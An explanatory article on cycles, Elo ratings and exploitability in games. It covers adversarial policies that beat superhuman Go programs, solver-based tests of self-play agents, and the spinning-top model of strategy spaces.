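# Non-transitivity and exploitability of superhuman game-playing agents

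## Strength, cycles and exploitability

Chess and Go players are usually ranked by strength on a single list, and people expect a higher-ranked player to beat a lower-ranked one. Computer programs now top both lists, well above the best humans. Using the lists to predict results assumes that a program that beats every champion will also beat everyone the champions beat. That isn't guaranteed, and it has proved false in Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers that won over 97% of games against a superhuman program without playing Go well.

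A strategy, or policy, is a complete rule for choosing moves in every situation. A program with fixed settings is one strategy, and changing a setting makes it a different one. The games discussed here are zero-sum, meaning one player's gain equals the other's loss. Because one side moves first in chess and Go, *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) treats two games, one from each seat, as a single contest. One strategy then beats another if its average result is above zero or, where only wins and losses count, if it wins more than half the time.

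A payoff table collects the average result of every player against every other. For rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss, it looks like this:

| | against rock | against paper | against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

A set of players is transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. The players in the table are not transitive, because paper beats rock and rock beats scissors, but paper loses to scissors. They form a cycle, in which each player beats the next and the last beats the first. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) describes most games that people play seriously as hybrids, with a transitive part and a cyclic part.

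Whether players can be ranked by strength depends on which players are in the set. Rock and paper can be ranked, with paper first, but adding scissors creates a cycle. An agent that has beaten every opponent so far may therefore still lose to a new one. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) points out that a zero-sum game need not have a best player.

### The Elo formula and where it fails

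The usual way to turn results into a list is the rating system that Arpad Elo proposed for chess in 1961. It gives each player one number, R, and predicts results from the differences:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Players with equal Elo ratings each have an expected score of 50%. A lead of 200 points raises the higher-rated player's expected score to 76%, and a lead of 400 raises it to 91%. After each game, the loser gives the winner points equal to a constant, commonly 16 or 32, multiplied by the difference between the actual and expected scores. An upset therefore moves the ratings more than an expected win does. The method is widely used outside chess, and Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, mention its use in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models.

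Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. Under the Elo formula, a 70% score corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(0.7/0.3), or about 147 points. If only the first two results are known, A should be rated 147 points above B and 294 above C, and should beat C about 84% of the time, but A actually beats C only 30% of the time.

Adding the missing matches doesn't help much. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that when every pair plays equally often, Elo ratings settle when each player's predicted total of wins equals the actual total. Each player in this cycle wins 70% of games against one opponent and 30% against the other, so each wins half their games overall. Equal ratings predict the same total, so all three players get the same rating and Elo predicts 50% for every match, an error of twenty percentage points each time. The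 paper also shows that ratings can reproduce a payoff table exactly if and only if the rating gaps implied by the results add up to zero around every loop of three players, and here they add up to about 442.

Since no set of ratings fits, the ones that come out depend on who happens to play whom. In the same example, with the average rating set to zero:

| Matches played | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
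| A–B and B–C only | +147 | 0 | −147 |
| B–C and C–A only | −147 | +147 | 0 |
| C–A and A–B only | 0 | −147 | +147 |
| All three, equally often | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Any of the three can come first. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, prove the general result that whenever the gaps fail to add up, at least two schedules lead to different final ratings. They also prove that under any one fixed schedule that links all the players, there is exactly one set of ratings at which the expected change is zero. This has a drawback, because settled ratings look trustworthy whether or not they predict anything. Balduzzi and colleagues note a related problem, which is that a player's rating rises if the organiser adds more copies of an opponent it beats, so a rock player can climb the table simply because more scissors players have joined.

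None of this needs an artificial example. Balduzzi and colleagues looked at three Go programs: a version of AlphaGo that relied on a network for judging positions, another that relied on a network for proposing moves, and a separate program called Zen. The position-judging version beat the move-proposing version in 70% of games, the move-proposing version beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the position-judging version in 60%. Elo ratings fitted to these three and five more AlphaGo variants named the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, report a similar loop among teams trained for simulated two-a-side soccer, in which each team won or drew between 59.7% and 71.1% of its matches against the next. (Draws count in the team's favour there, so the percentages overstate the margins.)

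Ratings based on games against a single opponent can mispredict results against other players. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) rated several chess models by their scores against Stockfish, a chess engine, set to play at a level of 2000. One of Badanin's own models was rated 1890, below two rivals at 2001 and 2021. Those ratings predict that it would score about 35% and 32% against them, but it scored 57.5% and 56.1%. Badanin then fitted one strength per player to all 64,746 games at once. The model rose to 2006, just above both rivals at their new ratings. The new ratings predict those two matches quite well, but they also imply that the model should score about 51% against Stockfish, when it actually scored about 35%. Badanin says that a single number per model cannot account for the remaining error.

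Elo can misrank players even when there is no cycle, because it assumes that rating gaps add up along a chain of players, which is a stronger assumption than transitivity. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) gives a family of three-player examples. Suppose the first player beats each of the others 55% of the time, and the second beats the third 99% of the time. The first player should rank highest because it is favoured against both others, but Elo ranks the second highest because it has more expected wins in total (0.45 + 0.99 = 1.44, against 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10). A wrong Elo forecast is therefore not enough to establish a cycle, which has to be checked in the payoff table.

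Ratings can still be useful. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues compared ranking methods on synthetic data and on the scores of Atari-playing programs, and found Elo consistently reliable in practice despite its known faults. But these programs were scored on separate tasks and never faced an opponent built to beat them.

### Best responses and exploitability

The best response to a fixed opponent is the strategy that scores highest against it. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one per player, where neither player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player zero-sum game, each equilibrium strategy guarantees its player a certain average result against any opponent, called the value of the game. If the players take turns in each seat, the value is zero because neither has an advantage over the other.

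A strategy's exploitability is how much more than the value of the game a best response wins against it. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero. In rock-paper-scissors, the only such strategy is to play each move with probability one third.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always throws paper wins half the rounds, ties a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 a round. Always throwing rock would break even against this player, and always throwing scissors would lose 0.25 a round. A mixture can only average these three results, so always throwing paper is the best response, and the player's exploitability is 0.25. The always-paper player loses every round to an opponent who always throws scissors, so its exploitability is 1. It beats the first player on average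 despite being four times as exploitable.

An adversarial policy is a strategy trained only to beat one particular opponent, called the victim, using legal moves. Training one is the practical way to estimate exploitability in a large game, because an exact answer would require searching the whole game tree, and Go has roughly 10^170 decision points. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) observe in *Approximate Exploitability* that once one player's strategy is fixed, the other faces a single-player problem, to which standard learning methods can be applied. The trained policy gives only a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, since a better attacker might win more, and a weakness may exist even if training fails to find it.

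### Three meanings of "strong"

People call a player strong when it has a high average against some field of opponents, when it beats a particular rival head to head, or when it is hard to exploit. These properties often occur together, which is presumably why people use one word for all of them, but a player can have one without the others. In a field of copies of the rock-heavy player above, always-paper has the best average and wins every pairing. The equilibrium player cannot be exploited, but it averages zero against that field because it never takes advantage of its opponents' mistakes.

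Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, measured the difference on 43 programs from old rock-paper-scissors competitions. A match lasts 1,000 rounds, so a program can study its opponent's habits and try to predict the next throw. For each program they worked out the average result against the whole pool and the loss to its worst opponent within the pool. Some of the figures, in points per match:

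| Player | Average against the pool | Loss to its worst opponent in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288.15 | 3.65 |
| Phasenbott | 232.25 | 111.71 |
| Biopic | 196.36 | 36.66 |
| Uniformly random | 0.00 | 9.31 |
| Always rock | −610.20 | 1000.00 |

Phasenbott has a better average than Biopic but loses three times as much to its worst opponent. The random player's true exploitability is zero, and the 9.31 probably comes from picking the largest of many noisy estimates. Greenberg, which won the second competition, has an excellent average and a low exploitability, but the exploitability figure in the last column was measured only against opponents that entered. When Lanctot and colleagues trained new attackers against each program in turn, the average loss across the pool rose from 316.1 to 420.3. They argue that neither a high average nor a low exploitability is enough to judge a player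 by, and the table supports this.

Exploitability can also fail to distinguish strong agents from weak ones. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that one clever line of play defeats with a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable because they lose every game to their best response, though the first is the better chess player. They suggest also considering how hard the winning line is to find, for instance how much training an attacker needs.

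A program that beats every champion would probably also do well against similar players, but those wins do not establish how exploitable it is. Only an exploitability of zero would guarantee that no opponent could beat it on average.

### Self-play, search and visits

Many of the strongest programs learn by self-play, playing against copies of themselves. This is sound in a transitive game, because a version that beats its predecessor also beats everyone the predecessor beat. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that always trains to beat its latest version goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, beating the previous version each time without improving overall. Chess and Go are far less cyclic, but a program trained this way still gets most of its practice in the kinds of position that its own play produces.

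During a game, such a program combines a neural network with tree search. The network takes a position and returns a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the final result. The search builds a tree of continuations from the current position. On each pass, it follows promising moves to a position it has not examined before, then uses the network's estimate of that position to update its evaluation of the moves that led there. In training, the network learns to predict which moves the search will favour and who will win, so the network and the search improve each other.

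A program's number of visits is the number of positions it examines by search before a move. More visits make the program stronger, but they also change its strategy. The same network may choose different moves in the same position at one visit and at ten thousand, and the best response to one version need not beat the other. A claim that an attacker defeats a program therefore means little without knowing how many visits the program had.

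## What game theory guarantees, and how far superhuman play is from perfect play

Every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies has a strategy with an exploitability of zero, provided that players may choose at random. This follows from the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. If A is the payoff table, and p and q are the probabilities with which the two players pick each strategy, then

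max_p min_q pᵀAq = min_q max_p pᵀAq = v

On the left, the first player commits to p and the opponent picks the best reply. On the right, the opponent commits first. The theorem shows that replying second gives no advantage once both players can randomise. Without randomness, whoever commits first in rock-paper-scissors loses. The value of the game, v, is zero when the players alternate seats, so some strategy at least breaks even against every opponent. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, rely on this to choose among AI agents when voters' preferences form a cycle. In that case, there may be no agent that beats all the others, but there is always a mixture of agents that nothing beats on average.

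### A limit on how badly a player can lose

Score a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and let the players alternate seats. If a player has exploitability e, no opponent can average more than e against it. An opponent that wins a fraction w of the games loses at most 1 − w of them, so it averages at least w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1. Since that average cannot exceed e,

w ≤ (1 + e)/2

The last column below converts each win rate into the Elo lead that would predict it.

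| Exploitability | Highest possible win rate against the player | Equivalent Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.02 | 51% | 7 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 35 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 70 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 191 |
| 0.94 | 97% | 604 |

The same inequality gives a lower bound on a program's exploitability from any opponent's win rate against it, regardless of how that opponent does against others. Wang and colleagues trained attackers that won over 97% of their games against a superhuman Go program, so at the settings they tested, that program's exploitability was at least 2 × 0.97 − 1 = 0.94, out of a possible 1.

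The inequality also limits cycles. Every member of a cycle loses to another member, so a player with an exploitability of zero cannot belong to one. Nearly unexploitable players can form a cycle, but only with small margins. If every member has an exploitability of at most 0.02, none can beat the next more than 51% of the time. A cycle with large margins therefore shows that its members are exploitable. In the loop of two AlphaGo versions and Zen described above, the win rates were 70%, 100% and 60%, so the losers' exploitabilities are at least 0.4, 1 and 0.2, assuming the programs alternated seats and the measured rates are accurate.

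Two unexploitable players can still differ a great deal against weak opponents. Suppose a game has only three strategies, with these average results:

| | against Steady | against Sharp | against Novice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Sharp | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Novice | −0.2 | −1 | 0 |

Neither Steady nor Sharp loses on average to any opponent, so both have an exploitability of zero, and they tie with each other. But Sharp beats Novice every time, while Steady beats Novice in only 60% of games, assuming no draws. In chess, a player like Sharp might choose positions in which a weaker opponent is likely to go wrong, while one like Steady might exchange pieces and settle for a draw. Sharp would finish far ahead of Steady in a tournament full of novices, but the minimax theorem gives no reason to prefer either.

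The guarantee also fails when there are more than two players. Suppose three people each choose heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two gives each of them one point. If everyone chooses at random with equal chances, everyone averages zero and nobody can gain by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium. But if two of them always choose heads, the third, still playing the equilibrium strategy, differs from them half the time and loses two points each time, an average of one point a round. This can happen without any agreement between the two, for example if they are copies of one program.

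### Splitting a payoff table into ratings and cycles

Most real payoff tables mix differences in strength with cycles, but the two can be separated. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, developed a method for doing this with data such as film and product ratings. The method uses least squares to fit ratings whose differences match the pairwise results as closely as possible, and treats the remainder as cyclic. They argue that a ranking should always come with a measure of its reliability, and use the size of the remainder as that measure. A large remainder means that the data have no good overall ranking, and it may reflect real cycles in the preferences or results rather than noise.

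Balduzzi and colleagues apply the method to game-playing agents. When the table includes every pair, each player's rating is simply the average of its row, counting zero for a match against itself. Suppose that A beats B by an average of 0.6, B beats C by 0.6 and C beats A by 0.2. With no draws, these are win rates of 80%, 80% and 60%. The ratings are:

- A: (0 + 0.6 − 0.2)/3 = 0.133
- B: (−0.6 + 0 + 0.6)/3 = 0
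- C: (0.2 − 0.6 + 0)/3 = −0.133

Subtracting the rating differences from the results leaves the cyclic part.

| Match | Actual margin | Difference in ratings | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +0.6 | +0.133 | +0.467 |
| B against C | +0.6 | +0.133 | +0.467 |
| C against A | +0.2 | −0.267 | +0.467 |

The remainder is a pure cycle, in which each player beats the next by the same amount. With three players, that amount is always the sum of the margins around the loop divided by three, here 1.4/3. The squares of the two parts add up to the square of the whole, with 0.107 from the ratings and 0.653 from the cycle making 0.76. By this measure, the cycle accounts for 86% of the table, and the ratings, which put A first, account for only 14%.

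However, a remainder doesn't prove that the players form a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, all by 0.6, the players are transitive. Their ratings are 0.4, 0 and −0.4, so A's predicted margin over C is 0.8 rather than 0.6, and the method leaves a cyclic part of 0.2 in every match. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* gives a more extreme example using a related method, which Bertrand and colleagues apply directly to the results without fixing the ratings first. In rare cases, this method splits a fully transitive table into cyclic parts only. This can happen because a cycle depends only on who beats whom, and the separate parts don't have to have the same winners as the original table.

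Jiang and colleagues also separate inconsistencies within groups of three from those that appear only around longer loops. When nearly all the inconsistency is within groups of three, they suggest that the broad order is probably sound even if the order of close neighbours is not. For example, people's preferences might form one loop among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and another among caviar, foie gras and truffles, while nearly everyone prefers the second group. For players this is only a rule of thumb, because the members of a loop of three can be far apart in rating. A weak specialist, for instance, might beat a champion but lose to an average player.

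### The disc game and self-play

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* proves that the same split exists for games with infinitely many agents, such as all the possible settings of a neural network. The paper uses the disc game as an example with no rating part at all. Each player is a point in a disc. If one player is at (x₁, y₁) and the other at (x₂, y₂), the first player's margin is

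x₁y₂ − y₁x₂

When players are points on a disc, the payoff between two of them is the product of their distances from the centre and the sine of the angle between them. A player beats anyone less than half a turn clockwise from it. Three players evenly spaced around the rim therefore form a rock-paper-scissors cycle. Every player's average payoff over the whole disc is zero, so they all have the same rating.

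Suppose a self-play learner starts at 12 o'clock on the rim of a disc of radius 1. The best response to that position is at 3 o'clock, and successive best responses then move to 6 o'clock, 9 o'clock and back to 12 o'clock. Each new version beats its predecessor by 1, the largest possible margin. But the player at 6 o'clock only ties with the original, and the player at 9 o'clock loses to it by 1.

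Smaller training steps don't solve this. A player improves most against its current version by moving clockwise, at a right angle to the line from the centre. The learner therefore circles the disc, and any finite step also takes it slightly outward until it reaches the rim. The unexploitable player is at the centre, where it ties with everybody. In a disc of radius 1, a player's exploitability is its distance from the centre, so the learner can keep beating its last version while becoming easier to exploit. A random choice among evenly spaced players on the rim would also tie with everybody, because their positions average to the centre.

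Self-play works well when ratings alone determine how likely each player is to win, because an improvement against one opponent is then an improvement against all of them. It also gives the learner an opponent of matching strength. If win probabilities follow the Elo formula, a learner gains almost nothing from playing a much weaker opponent, because it already wins nearly every game.

Balduzzi and colleagues extended Elo by giving each player a position in the disc as well as a rating, then adding the two predictions on a log-odds scale. They tested this on the eight Go programs. The total error (the square root of the summed squared errors) fell from 0.85 with plain Elo to 0.35. The new model also identified the correct favourite in all three matches of the AlphaGo–Zen loop, and its predicted win rates were all within five percentage points of the actual ones. Some of the improvement may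 just reflect a more flexible model, since two extra numbers per program is a lot for only 28 pairings.

### What it would take to be nearly perfect

Czarnecki and colleagues expect the cyclic part of games like chess and Go to shrink as players approach equilibrium. The limit on win rates supports this for players with low exploitability. It's less clear whether superhuman programs have low exploitability, since being superhuman only means beating people.

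In chess, as *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) explains, every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw if both sides play perfectly. A perfect player never makes a move that turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. Nobody knows how to play the openings of chess or Go perfectly, so researchers have to test programs in smaller games, in simple endings or against other players. (Researchers have computed a nearly unexploitable strategy for one form of poker, two-player limit hold'em.)

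Making few mistakes does not ensure low exploitability. In a two-player game without draws, one of the two seats wins with perfect play. A program that always makes the same move in the same position wins every game from that seat if it makes no mistakes there. When the players swap, a best response wins from the same seat, so each player wins half the games and the program's exploitability is 0. If the program makes even one mistake from the winning seat, in a position that an opponent can steer it into, a best response wins from both seats and the exploitability is 1. Programs that randomize their moves can have intermediate values, but a rare mistake can still make them much more exploitable if an opponent can bring it about regularly.

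### Tests against exact solvers

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) compared trained agents with exact solvers in two small games, Connect Four and Chomp. The agents used the method of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi through self-play and tree search. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four. In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a grid, along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever takes the top-left square loses. For each game and board size, the researchers trained three agents from different random starting points and checked 60 complete games of self-play.

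| Game | Moves matching the solver | Games without a mistake | Matches from random positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 33 of 56 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 14 of 35 |

In Connect Four, the first mistake came by about the second move on average. On both Chomp boards, it came on the opening move in every game. The Connect Four percentages probably overstate the number of mistakes that change the result under perfect play, because the solver gives better scores to quicker wins and slower losses. In one game that Kong and colleagues print, a player in a lost position chooses a faster loss, and they count this as a mistake. The Chomp figures don't have this problem because the solver only checks whether a move keeps a win.

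The agents did much better on square Chomp boards, finding the right move on every winning turn of the 9×9 and 10×10 sample games. A simple strategy wins on these boards. The player takes the square diagonally next to the losing one, which leaves two arms of equal length, and then copies each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. The agents played exactly this way. Rectangular boards have no such simple strategy, and the agents' play broke down when a single column was added.

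Kong and colleagues then added the solver's preferred moves to the training signal. On the 10×11 board, the new agents played all 60 games perfectly, but they chose a wrong move in 6 of 35 positions reached through random play. An agent can therefore have errors that don't appear in games against copies of itself but that a different opponent might expose, although some of those positions may be unreachable when the agent plays well. On the 9×10 board, 34 of 60 games were perfect. In Connect Four, the share of matching moves rose only to 84.9%, the first mistake came about four moves later, and no game was perfect.

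The researchers also found that mistakes can enter the training data. In 117 of the 814 Connect Four positions that the solver judged lost for the player to move, that player went on to win because its opponent made a mistake. The network learns from final results, so it would learn to treat those lost positions as good ones.

These tests show that agents trained by self-play with search can settle on imperfect play even in small games. They don't measure how far the best chess and Go programs are from perfect play. The agents trained on 7,000 games of Chomp or 14,000 of Connect Four, whereas AlphaZero trained on millions. Kong and colleagues also report no matches against people or strong programs, so their agents may not be superhuman.

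### Tests of a superhuman chess program

Leela Chess Zero, a much stronger program, combines a neural network with tree search. *On the Road to Perfection* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2021) counts its mistakes in endings with three and four pieces, using endgame tables that list the result of every such position under perfect play. The paper tests an intermediate and a strong version of Leela, each with search and with the network alone, which separates what the network has learned from what the search corrects. The tables give an exact answer for every position tested, but these positions are a tiny and simple part of chess. An error in one of them leads to a lost game only if an opponent can reach the position, and faultless play in them would reveal little about the opening.

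Researchers can also find errors without knowing the right answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) compares Leela's evaluations of positions that must have the same value, such as a position and its mirror image, or the positions before and after a player makes the only legal move. If two such evaluations differ by 0.4 on Leela's scale from −1 to 1, at least one is wrong by 0.2 or more. The tests covered 400,000 positions from a database of games and 200,000 artificial positions without pawns. Leela searched 400 positions for each evaluation. This method works on full-sized chess, but two evaluations can match and both be wrong, and a wrong evaluation does not always lead to a wrong move.

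In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) looked at individual failures. In one position, a queen sacrifice forced checkmate in two moves, but Leela's network did not identify the win without search. In another position, from a game against Stockfish, the network strongly favoured an inferior check, and the search failed to correct it. Zhou and Riis say the older search method of conventional chess engines would usually find the mate almost instantly.

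A search can miss a winning move like this because the network's probabilities decide where it looks. In the version that Kong and colleagues describe, the search repeatedly chooses the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + C × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Here Q is the current estimate of the result, P is the network's probability for the move, N is the total number of visits, n is the number of visits to that move, and C is a constant. If C is 1 and the network gives an untried move a probability of 0.001, its bonus is only 0.03 after 800 visits and 0.1 after 10,000, on a scale where a loss and a win are 2 apart. The bonus keeps growing, so a long enough search would try every move. But at ordinary search lengths, a program can play superbly in nearly all positions and still overlook a winning move in a few. A few examples are not enough to tell how common such positions are or whether an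 opponent could reach them deliberately.

### Go matches and handicap stones

Matches between successive Go programs give some idea of how much better than humans it was possible to play. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, and the next year a successor, AlphaGo Zero, beat that version 100–0. A player that wins 100 games out of 100 very probably has a true win rate above 97%, so the version that beat Lee had an exploitability of about 0.94 or more. Showing this required no special attack, because AlphaGo Zero was a better player.

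In Go, the weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, called handicap stones, which let people and programs have competitive games despite a large difference in strength. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat the open-source program KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in July 2026. Wang and colleagues attacked an earlier version of KataGo.

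Estimates put Shin's head start at about 18.5 points. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that Shin was 28.8 points behind when he resigned the first game. He won the next two by 4.5 and 11.5 points. Relative to his head start, he lost about 47 points in the first game, 14 in the second and 7 in the third. Each figure is the number of points Shin lost through mistakes minus the number KataGo lost the same way, so the match shows how the two players compare but not how far either was from perfect play. A perfect player in KataGo's place might have won all three games or might have done no better than KataGo.

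With so few games, even the comparison is uncertain. Someone who wins only 20% of such games would win at least two out of three about one time in ten. Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones, and International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that he had never beaten a similarly strong program in practice with that handicap. Still, some analysts had suggested before the match that he might need six stones, which now looks like far too many.

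The games also show why perfect play is not always the best way to beat a weaker opponent. If White begins a handicap game in a lost position, White can win only if Black makes mistakes. When only winning matters, all losing moves are equal under perfect play, though some are much harder for a human to answer. In the first game, KataGo played an unusual early move that Shin thought might have lost it a point, but the move made his preparation useless. After the match, he said that KataGo didn't take desperate risks when behind.

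Shin won the second game by following a known sequence of more than 50 moves that settled a quarter of the board, then cutting a large group of KataGo's stones in two, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. He played ordinary, very strong Go after months of studying KataGo, and said that people "simply cannot beat AI in an even game". The attackers that Wang and colleagues trained, however, beat the earlier version without a handicap.

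## The spinning-top model of strategy spaces

The attackers' wins over a superhuman Go program were surprising partly because strong players usually fall into a clear order. Czarnecki and colleagues had already offered an explanation for this order. They hypothesized that all the possible strategies for a game such as chess or StarCraft II form the shape of a spinning top when arranged by strength, with the strongest at the top and the width at each height showing how many strategies beat one another in cycles. The shape starts from a point at the bottom, becomes very wide at middling skill, and narrows again towards the Nash equilibrium at the top.

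In such a game, style would often decide matches between average players, so a single ranking would predict their results poorly. Among the best players, the stronger one would nearly always win. A cycle with large margins that includes a superhuman program should therefore be very rare.

### Why games that people enjoy might have this shape

The argument starts from the premise that a game needs both progress and variety to keep people playing. People who practise want to start beating those who have practised less, so skill has to carry over from one opponent to the next. Variety means that results also depend on the matchup. A chess opening can do well against some replies and badly against others, and two players of similar overall strength may have a lopsided record against each other. Losing to a particular style also shows a weaker player what to work on. Rock-paper-scissors offers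 variety without progress, and people rarely use it to compare players' skill.

These two features would produce a cone with a broad base. The lower tip comes from strategies that try to lose. Very few strategies manage to lose to every other strategy, because some of the others are trying to lose too. Czarnecki and colleagues call a game with the full shape a Game of Skill.

The model's account of the top of the shape also depends on the claim that variety fades as players improve. The paper presents this as a feature of the games people like and doesn't derive it from any rules. The claim is plausible because an expert has met most styles and learned to answer them, but that experience covers only styles that opponents have tried.

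### Cycles built from coded moves

The proof of the wide middle relies on players passing information to each other through their moves. If a player can choose among eight moves without settling the result, the choice carries three bits (2³ = 8). A game is n-bit communicative if each player can send the other n bits in this way while a win and a loss are both still possible. Rock-paper-scissors is zero-bit communicative because the first throw ends the round.

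Theorem 1 states that for any payoff table of wins, draws and losses among up to 2^n players, an n-bit communicative game contains a set of deterministic strategies whose results against one another match the table exactly.

In the proof, every strategy has an identity number and a copy of the table. Two opposing strategies use their first moves to spell out their numbers in binary, and either player can still win once both numbers are known. They then look up the result for their pairing in the table and follow an agreed line of play that leads to it, with the loser cooperating. In chess, the loser might walk its king into a checkmate. With n bits, the table can include up to 2^n players.

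Since the table can hold any results, it can contain a cycle of any length up to that limit. In the paper's example, the strategies are ranked and each beats all those below it, except that the lowest beats the highest. This creates a cycle containing every strategy.

Czarnecki and colleagues searched the game tree of noughts and crosses and found that the game is 5.58-bit communicative. As 2^5.58 is about 47.8, every possible 47-by-47 table of results occurs among its strategies. The tree for Go is far too large to search, but considering only moves on one half of the board gives at least 1,000 bits, so Go has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. For ten minutes of StarCraft, Dota or Quake, the figure is at least 36,000 bits, or four bits per decision at an assumed 15 decisions a second.

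These are lower limits, and the longest cycles may be much longer. Rock-paper-scissors has a cycle of three despite carrying no bits at all.

However, the strategies in the proof are artificial and weak. They spend the opening exchanging codes and then often lose on purpose. An ordinary competent player who doesn't know the code and plays to win would beat them easily. Czarnecki and colleagues say that people are unlikely to play this way. They place these strategies in the thick middle of the spinning top because the strategies are designed neither to win nor to lose in general.

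An anonymous NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Czarnecki and colleagues objected that the construction in its proof should work in almost any game with enough moves, even one with results assigned at random. If so, long cycles can't be what makes a game interesting. The objection is correct, but the theorem still holds. The proof shows that these games have room for enormous cycles among poor strategies, but Czarnecki and colleagues say that it does not establish the spinning-top shape.

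### Layers and Nash clustering

To find out whether a game has the spinning-top shape, researchers need a way to measure its height and width. The simplest case is a layered game, in which every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so cycles occur only within a layer. From the top down, the layers grow or stay the same size until the widest one, then shrink.

An example game has five strategies, A to E, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss. A, B and C beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. All three beat D, and the other four strategies all beat E.

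| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| D | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| E | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The trio is the top layer, D is the second and E is the third. This game is widest at the top, which the definition allows, so results about layered games apply whether or not the top is narrow.

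Real games rarely divide so neatly, because a single upset can merge two layers. Suppose D beat Rock but still lost to Paper and Scissors. D could no longer go in a layer below Rock, and Rock, Paper and Scissors have to stay together, so all four would have to share a layer.

Nash clustering is less strict. It finds an equilibrium of the whole table and puts every strategy that the equilibrium uses into the first cluster. It then removes those strategies, finds an equilibrium of what remains, and repeats until no strategies are left. If there are several equilibria, it takes the one that spreads probability most evenly across strategies, which makes the clusters unique. A strategy's height is its cluster's position, counting from the top, and the width at that height is the number of strategies in the cluster.

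In the original table, the equilibrium plays Rock, Paper and Scissors a third of the time each and never plays D or E, which lose to all three. After those three are removed, D forms the second cluster because it beats E, and E forms the third. The cluster sizes are 3, 1 and 1, the same as the layer sizes.

If D beats Rock again, it averages (1 − 1 − 1)/3, or −1/3, against the equal mixture of the trio, so D still has no weight in the equilibrium and the clusters don't change. D now beats Rock despite being in a lower cluster. D, Rock and Scissors also form a cycle across two clusters, in which D beats Rock, Rock beats Scissors and Scissors beats D.

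Theorem 2 describes the weaker order that remains, using a measure from *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* called relative population performance. One side chooses strategies from the first group, the other chooses from the second, and the first group's score is its average result when both sides play as well as they can. By the theorem, a higher cluster never scores below zero against a lower one. The mixture that defined the higher cluster was an equilibrium when the lower cluster's members were still in the table, so it at least breaks even against each of them. In the example, the trio scores +1 against D because its side can choose Paper.

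The theorem thus orders groups, in which other members can make up for the weakest one. A single program doesn't have that protection: if Rock were the only strong program anyone had built, D would beat it every time, even though Paper could have beaten D.

### How many opponents a learner needs

Czarnecki and colleagues use the same ideas to explain why several well-known programs trained against a whole population of opponents. In the five-strategy game, self-play climbs from E to D to the trio and then circles as before. If the learner has to beat all three members of the trio at once, it finds that nothing can, and the cycling stops. (In this small case, any two members would be enough.)

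The paper proves a general version for layered games. A learner keeps a fixed-size population of strategies and repeatedly replaces one with a new strategy that beats them all. This process is certain to settle at the top if the population is at least as large as the widest layer it still has to pass through. When every layer contains one strategy, a population of one is enough, and the process is ordinary self-play.

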